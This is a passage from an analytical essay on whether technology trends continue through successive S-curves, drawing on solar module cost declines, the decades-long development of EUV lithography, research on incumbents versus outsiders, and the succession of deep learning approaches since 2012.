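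A solar cell is a thin slice, or wafer, of silicon. Light frees electrons inside it, and an electric field built into the wafer drives them out through metal contacts as a current. Manufacturers wire several dozen cells together under glass to make a module, or panel. The trend metric is the price of a module per watt it produces in strong sunlight.

### The learning rate

Analysts usually plot this price against cumulative production, meaning everything the industry has ever made, instead of against time. The *learning rate* is the percentage by which the price falls each time cumulative production doubles. If it is constant, then

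price = P₀ × (Q / Q₀)^(−b)

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b),

where Q is cumulative production, P₀ is the price when production stood at Q₀, and b measures how steeply the price falls. VDMA's *International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaics (ITRPV)* (2026), from the German engineering association, gives a learning rate of 26% for 1976 to 2025, so b is about 0.43. Philipps and Warmuth (2026), in *Photovoltaics Report*, which the research institute Fraunhofer ISE publishes, put it at 26.7%.

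Manufacturers had shipped 3.1 gigawatts (GW) of modules by the end of 2003 and 3,178 GW by the end of 2025, almost exactly ten doublings. At a 26% decline per doubling, the price should have fallen to about 5% of its 2003 level (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.049).

The recent fall in prices was steeper. VDMA gets a learning rate of 41% using only the years from 2006 to 2025, and modules cost $0.09 per watt at the end of that period. But part of the drop reflects a glut. Factories shipped 706 GW of modules in 2025 and could have made about 1,460 GW, and sellers with idle factories accept thinner margins. Prices halved in 2023 (pv magazine, *ITRPV says solar module prices fell 50% in 2023*, 2024), then rose by about 9% in 2025 after China regulated the market.

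A steady learning rate also doesn't show that production causes the price to fall. Philipps and Warmuth report that the solar market has grown by about 27% a year. If the price had dropped by 10% a year for reasons unrelated to production, the chart would still show a straight line with a learning rate of 26%.

### Silicon and thin films

Thin-film modules absorb light in a layer a few micrometres thick, which manufacturers deposit on glass or another cheap base. For decades, many people expected them to replace silicon because they need no wafers. In 2025, they had about 2% of the market and crystalline silicon had 98%.

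The cost of silicon helps explain why another technology was expected to replace silicon modules and why none did. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) estimates that a silicon module cost $29.07 per watt to make in 1980, in 2015 dollars, of which $10.88, or 37%, was for silicon. By 2012 the whole module cost $1.08 per watt, including 14 cents for silicon. A rival that used no silicon could therefore have avoided more than a third of the cost in 1980, but only about a seventh in 2012.

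Thin films had an opportunity between 2005 and 2008, when a shortage sharply raised the price of purified silicon. Silicon producers responded by rapidly adding capacity, and by 2012 silicon was cheaper than it had been in 2001.

As late as 2018, Kavlak and colleagues recommended public research into other semiconductor materials in case silicon modules ran out of room for improvement. That was a reasonable precaution, but silicon modules have since become far cheaper, and no other material has replaced silicon.

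### Seven ways to cut the cost

To find out why costs fell, Kavlak and colleagues wrote the cost of a module as an equation. In simplified form, it is

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) / (power × yield).

The three costs and the power are per cell. Yield is the share of production good enough to sell. Power depends on the cell's area and its efficiency, which is the share of the sunlight's energy it turns into electricity. The silicon cost depends on the area and thickness of the wafer, the waste from cutting it, and the price of silicon. Other materials, such as glass and silver paste, cost more for larger cells. Factory costs include labour, electricity and equipment. A plant that makes ten times as many modules spends 46% less on these per module.

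Because these factors multiply, the saving from each depends on the order in which they change. Efficiency rose from 8% to 15.2% between 1980 and 2012. That rise would have saved $13.77 per watt if it had happened before the other changes, but only 97 cents if it had happened after them, when modules were already cheap. Kavlak and colleagues avoid choosing an order by combining the logarithm of each change with an average of the costs it affected. For efficiency, this gives a saving of $6.30 per watt, or 23% of the total decline.

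| Factor | 1980 | 2012 | Share of decline, 1980–2001 | Share of decline, 2001–2012 | Share of decline, 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 8% | 15.2% | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cost of other materials per area | – | – | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Silicon price per kg | $126 | $26 | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Silicon used per wafer, including waste | 2.5 mm | 0.4 mm | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Wafer area | 90 cm² | 243 cm² | 11% | 16% | 11% |
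| Plant size per year | 1 MW | 1,000 MW | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Yield | 75% | 95% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Remaining factory costs | – | – | −5% | 4% | −4% |

The last column mostly reflects the years before 2001, when costs fell by $25 per watt, compared with $3 afterwards. But costs fell faster in percentage terms in the second period, by 11% a year instead of 9%. After 2001, efficiency dropped from the largest cause to the fourth largest, and cheaper silicon contributed almost nothing. Larger factories became the main source of savings. The trend continued because manufacturers could still improve some factors after progress on others had slowed.

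Efficiency has a physical ceiling because light with too little energy passes through silicon without freeing an electron, and light with more than enough loses the excess as heat. VDMA puts the theoretical limit for an ordinary silicon cell at around 30% and the practical limit at about 27%. Raising efficiency from 8% to 30% could alone have cut the cost per watt by a factor of 3.75 at most. The actual fall was more than 300-fold, from a cost of $29 per watt in 1980 to a price of $0.09 in 2025. Efficiency was close to the limit of its S-curve while the cost per watt was still falling.

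Single-thread computing speed could not be improved in as many ways, because the lower limit on voltage blocked the main route to faster chips. But the factors in solar costs have limits too. Yield cannot exceed 100%, and wafers can get only so thin before they break. A factor can also lose influence without reaching a limit. In 2012, a further 25% cut in the price of silicon would have lowered module costs by less than 4%. Materials other than silicon made up half the cost by then, and VDMA still lists silver and aluminium among the costs that are hard to reduce.

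Kavlak and colleagues attribute 59% of the decline in cost from 1980 to 2012 to research and development, 22% to economies of scale and 7% to learning through routine production. They used judgement to assign each factor to a cause, for example splitting the savings on other materials equally between research and scale, so these figures are rougher than those in the table. They also estimate that policies to expand the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity, contributed about 60% of the decline through private research, larger factories and learning. As with faster aircraft, somebody had to pay for cheaper solar panels before they were competitive.

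Green (2019), in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, objects that this breakdown overlooks chance interactions between people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. The equation shows which factors changed, but not how likely anyone was to improve them. Another industry with as many costs to cut might have cut them less without similar luck.

Panels are also only part of what buyers pay for. According to an MIT report on a later study by the same group, installation practices, permits and other "soft technology" contributed only 10–15% of the decline in the cost of complete solar systems, and their growing share of the total cost could slow future savings. A chart of system costs would therefore show a smaller decline than a chart of module prices.

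### Changes inside the silicon cell

Defenders of premise 2 can reply that silicon cells also went through switches between designs. Most of the new designs dealt with the same problem, which is that many freed electrons are lost at the cell's surfaces and metal contacts before they can contribute to the current.

The older standard design, the *aluminium back-surface field*, covers the rear of the wafer with aluminium, which creates an electric field that keeps most electrons away from the contact. *PERC* cells put an insulating layer between the silicon and most of the metal, which touches the wafer only through small openings. *TOPCon* cells separate the metal from the wafer completely, using an oxide layer so thin that electrons can tunnel through it. *Heterojunction* cells protect both sides of the wafer with thin layers of non-crystalline silicon. Manufacturers also switched from wafers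 made of many crystals to wafers cut from a single crystal, and by 2023 they had stopped mass-producing the multi-crystal type.

These designs replaced one another quickly. TOPCon overtook PERC in 2024, and in 2025 PERC had about 14% of the market. VDMA expects PERC to disappear within ten years.

None of these changes was a switch by the strictest criterion applied to transistors, which requires a new physical principle. If a new architecture is enough, there have been at least two switches, from the aluminium design to PERC and then to TOPCon. But these two explain little of the long trend, because PERC didn't take over the market until the late 2010s and module costs had already fallen 27-fold by 2012. Each new design also brings only a modest benefit. PERC modules convert 21.7% of the sunlight and TOPCon modules 23.5%, which lowers the cost per watt by about 8% if a square metre costs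 the same to make. A doubling of cumulative production has coincided with a price cut more than three times as large.

A better reply considers the machinery and materials as well as the cell design. In *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs*, Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues (2025) identify 81 innovations since 1970, about half of which affected modules. Many came from other industries, especially semiconductors and electronics. One example is the wire saw, which replaced an older type of saw for slicing blocks of silicon into wafers. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that its faster cutting and lower silicon waste alone reduced the cost of a module from $29 to $24 per watt. The savings came gradually because early wire saws handled thin wafers slowly, and their wires and abrasives cost more than the old saw's supplies until the mid-1990s.

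The wire saw replaced another kind of saw, so the decline in solar costs could be the sum of many small S-curves. Kavlak and colleagues don't claim that their list of innovations is complete, and they estimated the effects of very few of them, so nobody knows how much of the decline came from replacing tools and how much from improving them. But even if replacements account for most of the decline, the industry found them while keeping the silicon cell. Premise 2 would then hold for solar power only if "successor" included new saws and pastes. Incremental research can find successors of that kind, contrary to premise 5.

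Solar power is therefore a limited counterexample. It shows that a trend can last for fifty years within one technology, defined as a platform with a single physical principle. It does not show that this can happen without replacing the technology's parts, or that it would happen with a metric that depends on a single physical quantity.

### Tandem cells in 2026

The most likely way past silicon's efficiency limit is to add a second material on top of the silicon. In a *perovskite-silicon tandem*, that material is a *perovskite*, one of a family of crystals that manufacturers can deposit as thin films. The perovskite layer absorbs the more energetic light and lets the rest through to the silicon, so less of the light's energy turns into heat.

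Philipps and Warmuth report that the best laboratory cells reach 27.9% efficiency with silicon alone and 26.9% with perovskite alone, and that tandem cells could reach up to 35%. Mass production of tandems has not begun. VDMA's 2026 roadmap, which draws on a survey of companies and research institutes, gives the start as around 2027 in one place and after 2028 in another, and notes that earlier predictions of the date were unreliable. It forecasts that tandems will have a market share of over 17% by 2036, which would require very rapid growth.

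By then, VDMA expects tandem cells in mass production to be 32.3% efficient, compared with 27.3% for the best ordinary silicon cells. At the same cost per area, that would lower the cost per watt by about 15%, less than a doubling of production typically does. But the extra layer will add to the cost. Like thin films before them, tandems have to compete with a product that keeps getting cheaper, and VDMA warns that immature technologies will struggle unless they offer a lower cost per watt from the start.

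Manufacturers can build tandems on top of existing silicon cells, an advantage that thin films lacked. New TOPCon and heterojunction factories could supply the lower half. If tandems succeed, they will prolong the use of silicon wafers.

### Forecasts of a plateau

Official forecasters have repeatedly expected annual solar installations to level off. The best-known example is the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a graph by Auke Hoekstra that compares the agency's projections with actual growth. Year after year, the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest data, then projected that annual installations would stay roughly constant.

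The IEA's 2015 outlook projected that annual solar additions would stay below their 2013 level until at least 2035, according to critics quoted in pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*. By 2025, annual additions were more than ten times their 2013 level. pv magazine also reported on a study which found that the outlooks published from 1993 to 2022 had largely underestimated solar growth throughout. The IEA's scenarios assumed particular government policies and were not simple predictions, but underestimating growth for so many years suggests that its models also left out much of the fall in costs and its effect on demand.

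The IEA expects new solar capacity to fall from 634 GW in 2025 to 547 GW in 2026, the first decline in over a decade, according to Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*. The research firm BloombergNEF predicts 556 GW for 2026, down from the 649 GW it predicted in August. Both attribute the decline to China, where a reform made solar producers sell their electricity on the open market at much lower prices. They expect annual additions to start growing again in 2027, but to reach only around 630–660 GW by 2030. The trade association SolarPower Europe also points to congested grids and negative electricity prices, as TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installs Hit 664 GW In 2025; 8% Drop Ahead* reports.

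These forecasts are about adoption, and none of the causes is a limit of the silicon cell. But slower adoption can slow the fall in prices. If shipments stay at 706 GW a year, cumulative production will take 4.5 years to double and another nine years to double again. If the learning rate stays at 26%, the price would fall by about 6.5% a year during the first doubling and 3.3% a year during the second, compared with 10% when the market was growing by 27% a year.

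## Where successor technologies come from: lead times, incumbents and outsiders

Researchers have been making perovskite-silicon tandem cells for about a decade, but no factory mass-produces them yet. A technology's *lead time* is the number of years from its first working demonstration to its use in volume. In hardware it has often exceeded a decade, so a trend that needs a successor soon depends on work that began long ago. In larger samples, incumbents, the companies that sell the old technology, have a better record of developing successors than a popular theory predicts. The theory is that they rarely start such work, and they do often take over ideas that began elsewhere.

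### Lead times

| Technology | First demonstration | First use in volume | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate-all-around transistor | 1988 (Toshiba) | 2022 (Samsung) | 34 |
| EUV lithography | 1986 (NTT) | 2019 (Samsung and TSMC) | 33 |
| FinFET | 1989 (Hitachi) | 2011 (Intel) | 22 |
| Heat-assisted recording | 2009 (Seagate, with a laser-heated antenna) | 2025 (Seagate) | 16 |
| Giant magnetoresistive heads | 1988 (physicists in France and Germany discover the effect) | 1997 (IBM) | 9 |
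| Turbojet | 1937 (engines on test benches in Britain and Germany) | 1944 (British and German fighters) | 7 |
| Backpropagation | 1986 (American university researchers) | About 1996 (machines that read cheques) | 10 |
| Attention | 2014 (University of Montreal) | 2016 (Google Translate) | 2 |
| Reasoning by chain of thought | 2022 (Google) | 2024 (OpenAI's o1-preview) | Almost 3 |

These lead times depend heavily on which events one counts as the start and end. Samsung put stacked nanosheets into production 34 years after Toshiba's 1988 transistor, but that transistor stood upright on the wafer and looked little like them. Counting from the nanosheet chip that IBM and its partners presented in 2017 shortens the lead time to five years. For backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust each weight in a neural network, the end date is uncertain. Counting to 2012, when networks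 trained with it took over image recognition, gives a lead time of 26 years, but banks were already using such networks to read cheques in the 1990s.

Attention (the way transformers weigh their inputs) and chain of thought (the steps a reasoning model writes out) spread quickly because companies could run them on the kinds of chips they already used. Backpropagation took longer, partly because the computers of 1986 were too slow and the training datasets too small to show what large networks could do. Lead times in AI can therefore be short when the hardware is ready, but three examples are too few to establish what is typical.

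### EUV from 1986 to 2019

The mirrors that made EUV lithography possible came out of research on X-ray telescopes and microscopes. Hiroo Kinoshita, an engineer at the Japanese telephone company NTT, wanted to print chips with far shorter wavelengths than a mercury lamp produces but had no lens or mirror that could focus them. Then he came across an American paper on mirrors with many thin layers. He tested such mirrors and presented his first focused images to a sceptical audience at a Japanese physics meeting in 1986, according to *Hiroo Kinoshita*, a profile by the optics society SPIE.

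Naulleau (2019), in *EUV Lithography*, gives the resolution of the images as 4 micrometres, about five times coarser than the lines factories were already printing with mercury lamps. A forecaster who compared the two technologies on performance alone would have had no reason to take EUV seriously.

American researchers met similar resistance. In 1986 a group at AT&T's Bell Laboratories asked the US government to fund a related proposal. VerWey (2024) reports in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* that the reviewers thought silicon chips would never need features as small as 100 nm. Four years later, AT&T printed features of 50 nm. Hofman recounts that at Lawrence Livermore, a US government laboratory, Andrew Hawryluk presented a design to an audience so hostile that he vowed never to talk about EUV again. A week later William Brinkman of Bell Labs called him, and went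 on to secure government money for research at Livermore and Sandia, another national laboratory.

Between 1989 and 1993, researchers published only about 15 papers a year on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. In 1993 they dropped the name "soft X-ray projection lithography", partly because a different X-ray method was doing badly. They chose a name that sounded like deep ultraviolet lithography, which factories already used.

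Intel then became the main backer. Its chief executive, Andy Grove, approved $200 million for EUV in 1992. When the Department of Energy later cut its own funding, Intel paid to keep the American researchers together, and in 1997 it led the formation of a consortium called EUV LLC. The members committed $250 million to three national laboratories. In return, Intel got access to more than 100 researchers and rights to the consortium's inventions. According to SPIE, Grove pounded the table in anger at the idea of a billion-dollar bet on EUV, while Gordon Moore saw no alternative.

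The EUV LLC consortium needed a company to build the machines. The US government would not let it license the technology to Japanese manufacturers, which ruled out Nikon and Canon, the market leaders of the mid-1990s. ASML joined in 1999 after promising to build an American factory and buy 55% of the machine's components from American suppliers. The consortium had hoped to have a machine ready for factories in 2004. When it closed that year, it had built a working prototype, but a production machine was still many years away.

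Many experts gave up on EUV around this time. At a 2005 conference, one keynote speaker predicted that "no one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV". ASML still shipped two prototypes to research centres in 2006, and in 2008 one of them made the first full test chips. Samsung received a pre-production machine in 2010. The price had risen to $120 million, from the $15–20 million that ASML and Nikon were quoting in 2001.

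The light source delayed the project longest. Six designs competed in the consortium's early years, and its researchers ranked last the one that eventually won, a plasma made by firing a laser at tin. For several years its output stayed at a few watts. The American company Cymer got past 10 watts by 2013 by firing a weak laser pulse before the main one, but factories needed 250 watts. ASML was short of cash, and in 2012 its three most important customers agreed to buy shares and fund the remaining work, with $4 billion from Intel and $1 billion each from Samsung and TSMC. ASML used its stronger position to buy Cymer. Samsung and TSMC shipped the first products made with EUV in 2019.

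### Where the 33 years went

Developing the idea took roughly seven years, from Kinoshita's images to 1993, by which time researchers had printed fine patterns and agreed on a programme. Engineers then spent about thirteen years on mirrors, masks and complete machines before the 2006 prototypes. Work by suppliers and customers took up most of the last thirteen years. Cymer had to raise the power of the light source, and chipmakers had to adapt their resists, masks and design software. Chipmakers could not begin much of this learning until they had a machine, and Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme, told Hofman that it took them one or two product generations after the machine's launch.

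Some of the delay came from a lack of need, though it is hard to say which years. In its mid-1990s roadmap, the industry called for a new kind of lithography by 2005, so EUV was hardly late before then. Improvements to older scanners, including immersion and multiple patterning, made EUV less urgent in the early 2000s. The lack of need kept the field small and its budgets uncertain. But it explains little of the delay after 2006, when customers were impatient. Benschop recalls that they publicly criticised ASML because the light source was nowhere near as powerful as the company had promised. He had once predicted volume production in 2006 and later admitted that EUV was "13 years late".

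The number of people working on EUV grew far more than the pace of progress. VerWey cites a list of about 300 researchers who made important contributions up to 1996, and counts more than 2,800 authors in the literature that a standard history of EUV covers. The two counts use different criteria, but the field clearly became much larger. Production was still more than twenty years away in 1996, and the additional people were solving harder and more practical problems. Developing the idea took only about a fifth of the total time, so having it earlier would have saved seven years at most.

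### The candidates that failed

The lead-time table includes only technologies that succeeded, so it is a poor guide to how candidates usually fare. In 1997 SEMATECH, an American chip industry consortium, asked a task force to identify the most promising successors to optical lithography. The task force ranked X-ray proximity lithography, electron projection and ion projection ahead of EUV, but the industry abandoned all three.

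X-ray proximity lithography was the leading candidate at the start of the 1980s, with IBM and NTT behind it. Because it had no optics to shrink the image, the mask needed features as small as those on the chip and had to sit within a few micrometres of the wafer. For features below 100 nm, diffraction also blurred the pattern unless engineers controlled that gap very precisely. IBM and NTT gave up because they could not make suitable masks. Canon, which had also invested heavily, stopped in 2001.

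Electron projection failed mainly because it was too slow. The electrons heated and distorted the mask, and limits on the beam current restricted how many wafers a machine could process per hour. ASML closed its electron-beam venture in 2001 and concentrated on EUV. Nikon continued working on electron projection until 2005. Ion projection had a similar throughput problem, and its ion sources were large and expensive.

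Lasers with a wavelength of 157 nm were another failed candidate, although they required a much smaller change than EUV did. Counting them, one of five candidates succeeded, with a lead time of 33 years. The median lead time for all five has no finite value, because the other four never succeeded. This failure rate matters most to a company that has to choose one candidate. The trend could continue if any one of them worked, and older scanners sustained it in the meantime.

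Reaching the market doesn't guarantee success either. In *Demystifying Disruption*, Sood and Tellis (2010) followed 36 technologies that companies had put on sale, using the same definition of a platform technology as in their earlier study of S-curves. Of these, 45% neither overtook the dominant technology in performance nor brought down the leading company that used it. Some of the newer ones may still do so, but the split between technologies introduced before and after 1960 suggests that lack of time is only part of the reason.

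### Whether successors already exist

In most of the hardware cases here, someone had demonstrated the successor before the old technology ran into serious trouble. Fin-shaped transistors worked in 1989, when flat ones were still shrinking easily. Physicists discovered giant magnetoresistance three years before the older magnetoresistive heads went on sale. Turbojets ran on test benches two years before a piston-engined aeroplane set a long-lasting speed record. Heat-assisted recording is a borderline case, because Seagate demonstrated it at about the time growth in disk density was slowing.

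This pattern is partly a product of hindsight. Once a technology has succeeded, historians can nearly always find an early version of it, and one with a twenty-year lead time must have started well before anyone bought it. But the same laboratories were also developing X-ray masks and superconducting computers, which did not succeed. SEMATECH's experts had EUV on their list in 1997 and still preferred three technologies that failed.

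A list of candidates also does not guarantee that any of them will work, as the search for a lower-voltage transistor has shown. Even if Kurzweil was right that computing already had many possible successors in 2000, he could still be wrong that one of them would take over on schedule.

If deep learning needs a successor within a few years, the basic idea for it has probably already appeared in a paper. Researchers would still have to pick that idea out from many results that look unpromising, then make it work at scale. Automated researchers might be better or worse at these tasks than at having original ideas.

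### Why incumbents might miss a successor

Whether a technological change hurts incumbents may depend on whether it builds on their skills or makes them obsolete. In 1986 the management scholars Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson called the first kind of change competence-enhancing and the second *competence-destroying*. As Sood and Tellis summarise the argument, incumbents should fail only when the new technology destroys their expertise. Makers of vacuum tubes faced such a change, but chipmakers since 2003 mostly have not.

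*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) identifies a less obvious danger to established firms. An *architectural innovation* changes how a product's parts work together but leaves most of the parts themselves unchanged. An established firm has built its knowledge of those connections into its departments and routines. The paper argues that the firm therefore has difficulty even recognising that this knowledge has become useless.

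Their evidence came from an earlier period of lithography equipment. In the early 1970s, Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners, machines that pressed the mask against the wafer. The next generation of aligners left a small gap between mask and wafer. Most of the parts were familiar, but the accuracy of the gap depended on how several parts worked together. Kasper's engineers treated the new machine as a contact aligner with a gap added. When customers complained, the engineers blamed the customers' processing, and they dismissed Canon's better machine as a copy of their own. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

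Christensen found the same division in hard disks. *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992), the companion to his paper on component S-curves, reports that newcomers had an advantage in architectural innovation but not in components. The best-known examples are the changes from 8-inch disks to 5.25-inch and then 3.5-inch ones. Newcomers started each change, and the previously dominant firms lost their position.

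New recording technologies were components in this sense, and incumbents introduced them. IBM brought magnetoresistive and giant magnetoresistive heads to market, and Seagate did the same with heat-assisted recording. Incumbents thus supplied the successors that kept areal density rising, even though the hard disk industry is famous for outsiders defeating incumbents. The lesson of Christensen's disk drives for the technological trend is therefore different from their lesson for the fate of companies.

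Christensen later broadened his argument into the theory of disruptive innovation, in which outsiders begin with a product that is worse by the usual measure but appeals to a small group of customers for another reason. Because their best customers don't want the product, incumbents ignore it until it is good enough for the main market. The theory became very popular, but MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* points out that researchers had seldom tested whether it holds in general, and that the original evidence came mainly from hard disks.

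### How often outsiders succeed

In *The Incumbent's Curse?*, Chandy and Tellis (2000) wanted a sample that nobody had chosen to illustrate a theory. They took 49 types of consumer durables and office products that each sold over a million units in 1994, and identified the 93 most significant innovations in them since 1850. They found reliable data for 64. Three experts rated how different each technology was from the previous one and how much it improved the product for customers, and 53 scored high enough on both scales to count as radical.

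Incumbents introduced 47% of the radical innovations and outsiders 53%, a difference too small to be statistically significant. But the incumbents' share rose from 27% (8 of 30) before the Second World War to 74% (17 of 23) after it. Chandy and Tellis suggest that later technologies were more complex and required more money, and that large companies had learned to let their divisions compete. The watchmaker Hattori-Seiko, for example, developed its 1969 quartz watch through an internal contest, although quartz threatened its own mechanical watches.

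The study's sample includes only products that eventually sold in large numbers, so it cannot show how many radical projects incumbents or outsiders failed to complete. The study also credits each innovation to the company that first sold it rather than to its inventor, so an incumbent that buys a start-up's idea and turns it into a product gets the credit.

Sood and Tellis tested the theory of disruption more directly with their 36 technologies, which came from seven markets: lighting, data transfer, computer memory, printers, monitors, music recording and painkillers. They included every platform technology that had been commercialised in each market, so the sample was not limited to successes. They counted a *technology disruption* when a new technology overtook the dominant one on the main measure of performance, and a *firm disruption* when a company using the new technology overtook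 the largest company using the most popular one.

Contrary to the theory, incumbents introduced 53% of the technologies that started out with worse performance. They also caused half of the technology disruptions and 62% of the firm disruptions. The published version of *Demystifying Disruption* (2011) concludes that technologies introduced by outsiders were significantly less likely to disrupt the market.

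That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The reported percentages imply only eight cases of firm disruption, five from the 17 technologies that incumbents introduced and three from the 19 that outsiders introduced. If one of the five had come from an outsider's technology instead, the rates would have been nearly equal. The statistical model also has six explanatory variables besides time, which is a lot for eight events. The data count against Christensen's claim that outsiders led in every case, but they don't show that incumbents have a general advantage.

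Sood and Tellis count any company that is new to a market as an outsider, so RCA, a large electronics manufacturer, was an outsider when it introduced LED lighting in 1971. This definition groups start-ups with large companies from neighbouring industries, which have little in common with them except having no old products to protect in that market.

### Inventing a technology and producing it

*Creating Radical Technologies and Competencies* (Kim, Agarwal and Goldfarb, 2026) explains how incumbents can win a market even when outsiders do much of the inventing. It studies bionic prosthetics (artificial limbs with electronics and powered controls) from 1974 to 2018. About 80% of the firms that invested in the technology were start-ups or companies from other industries. But makers of mechanical limbs, such as the German firm Ottobock, pioneered the products and came to dominate the market.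 They combined other firms' components with their own to make complete limbs. The start-ups, many of them founded by academics or users, made money mostly through alliances or by selling themselves to larger companies.

Kim and colleagues also object to how earlier researchers defined a radical technology. If a technology counts as radical only when it makes incumbents' skills obsolete, incumbents cannot pioneer a radical technology. They propose calling a technology radical if it uses a new principle for its purpose, whoever introduces it. This definition is close to the strictest criterion for a switch in the history of transistors.

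The work on EUV was divided similarly. NTT was a telephone company, Bell Labs belonged to another, and the national laboratories made no lithography machines. ASML, which brought EUV to volume, already sold conventional scanners and was the second-largest lithography company in 2000. According to VerWey, ASML makes only about 15% of an EUV machine itself, so much of its contribution was making other companies' parts work together. Its experience with earlier scanners helped with this, even though the light, mirrors and vacuum were new.

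But two other incumbents, Canon and Nikon, abandoned EUV, Canon by 2009 and Nikon in 2011. Neither had overlooked the technology, as Kasper might have, but they had spread their efforts over rival methods, and American policy had kept them out of the best-funded consortium. Intel, which did more to fund EUV than any other chipmaker, began using it in production only in 2023, four years after Samsung and TSMC. Comparing incumbents with outsiders does not explain why one incumbent won and two others lost.

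The turbojet also came from outsiders, this time further from the engine industry, and incumbents again supplied much of the production capacity. Frank Whittle was an officer in the Royal Air Force, and Hans von Ohain was a young physicist hired by the aircraft maker Heinkel. Neither worked for a maker of piston engines. The companies that first built jet engines in volume, Junkers in Germany and Rolls-Royce in Britain, were established makers of piston engines.

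### Where AI's advances came from

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton created AlexNet at the University of Toronto in 2012. They were outsiders to mainstream computer vision, where most researchers still designed by hand the features a program should look for. But they had experience with neural networks. Hinton had co-written the 1986 paper on backpropagation and had worked on neural networks through decades when most of the field preferred other methods.

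The transformer came from an incumbent. Google already ran the world's best-known translation service on an older kind of neural network with attention, and its researchers designed the transformer partly to improve translation. Google used transformers in its search engine within a few years, but OpenAI, founded in 2015, used them to build the first widely popular chatbot. Google was therefore not the first to exploit one of the most important uses of its own invention. Similarly, the small company Optel introduced liquid-crystal displays, but Samsung later came to dominate the market.

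Reasoning models also came from incumbents in language models. Google researchers showed in January 2022 that large language models solved more problems when the prompt included worked examples with intermediate steps. More than two and a half years later, OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to reason in such steps. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months after that and published its method, so an outsider could at least catch up quickly.

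The source of the three advances therefore shifted from a university to large companies, similar to the shift that Chandy and Tellis found after the Second World War. Rising costs may explain this. The Toronto researchers trained AlexNet on two graphics cards made for video games, which a university could easily afford. Chain of thought helped only very large models, which few organisations had in 2022. If the next successor is better only at great scale, outsiders may be unable to demonstrate its advantage even if they think of it first. But three cases cannot establish a trend, and the pattern depends on which advances are chosen, since attention came from a university two years after AlexNet.

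Several prominent researchers have left incumbents to pursue approaches they think those companies neglect. Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which develops *world models*, systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change rather than the next piece of text. At about the same time, David Silver, who had led work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence. He wants AI systems to learn mainly from their own experience through reinforcement learning, and less from human-written text.

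As companies, these laboratories are outsiders, but their founders learned the field at the incumbents. They also still use neural networks, so if they succeed, the result might be a new sub-paradigm within deep learning rather than a replacement for it. The historical samples are of little help in estimating their odds. In Sood and Tellis's data, three of the 19 technologies that outsiders introduced led to a firm disruption, but those technologies were already on sale, and a new laboratory still has to bring one to market.

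A laboratory with a successful idea does not always become an independent rival to the incumbents. The AlexNet researchers had formed a small company, and Google bought it in March 2013, about half a year after their network won the image-recognition contest that made it famous.

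## Deep learning since 2012 as a series of S-curves

AlexNet won its contest when older methods of image recognition seemed to be stalling, as a successor should if progress comes from stacked S-curves. Later advances in deep learning fit that pattern less well. Premise 3 holds that deep learning's progress is a trend of this kind, in which one approach after another ran into falling returns and gave way to the next. The table lists the main candidates since 2012:

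| Approach | What it changed | Falling returns beforehand | Replaced or added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | Networks learn visual features from data | Yes, over two years | Replaced hand-designed features |
| Recurrent networks | Networks process text in order, with a memory | Not examined here | Used for language alongside convolutional networks |
| Transformer | Networks process a whole passage at once | A known bottleneck, but no plateau | Replaced recurrent networks |
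| Scaled pretraining | One large model learns from broad text | None clear | Added |
| Instruction tuning | Models follow requests | None clear | Added |
| Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning | Models work through problems in steps | Disputed | Added |
| Agents | Models use tools over many steps | None clear | Added |

### Convolutional networks

In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and an error meant that the correct category was not among a program's five best guesses. Before 2012, the leading entrants relied on hand-designed features. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012, the runner-up, which still used hand-designed features, had an error rate of 26.2%, while AlexNet, a *convolutional network*, had 16.4%. A convolutional network applies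 the same small grid of weights at every position in an image, so it can recognise a pattern wherever it appears.

Three contests are too few to establish a plateau, but the switch to deep convolutional networks is clear, since the vast majority of entries used them a year later.

Progress with these networks was also fast at first and then slowed. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error rates as 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the task. The error rate fell by 47% in 2015 and then by about 21% a year. But a trained person gets about 5% wrong, so by 2017 the contest could measure little further progress. This slowdown did not prompt the next switch, to the transformer, which came out of work on translation.

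### From recurrent networks to the transformer

A *recurrent network* processes a text one word at a time and updates a running summary after each word. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the summary loses information from early in the text, and that the computer cannot calculate the summary at word 100 until it has the one at word 99. Training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, however many chips are available.

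Researchers first added attention to recurrent networks to help with the memory problem. The transformer kept attention and dropped the running summary. But the computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length, because the network compares every pair of positions.

Recurrent networks were still improving when *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. The paper acknowledged recent gains in efficiency and quality but argued that "the fundamental constraint of sequential computation" remained. This resembles the reasoning of the turbojet's inventors, who also acted on a predicted limit, but the transformer was ahead from the start. On a standard test of English-to-German translation, the best earlier single model scored 26.0 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. A small transformer scored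 27.3 with about a sixth of the training compute, and a larger one scored 28.4 with slightly more compute than the earlier model.

### What the transformer was worth

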